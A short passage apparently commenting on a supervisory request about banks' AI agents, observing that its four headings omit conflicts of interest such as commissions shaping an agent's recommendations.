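The request has four headings: uses, benefits and risks; data and training; agents' actions and controls; and cybersecurity. None mentions conflicts of interest, although a bank could describe under "controls" how it stops commissions from influencing its agent's recommendations.
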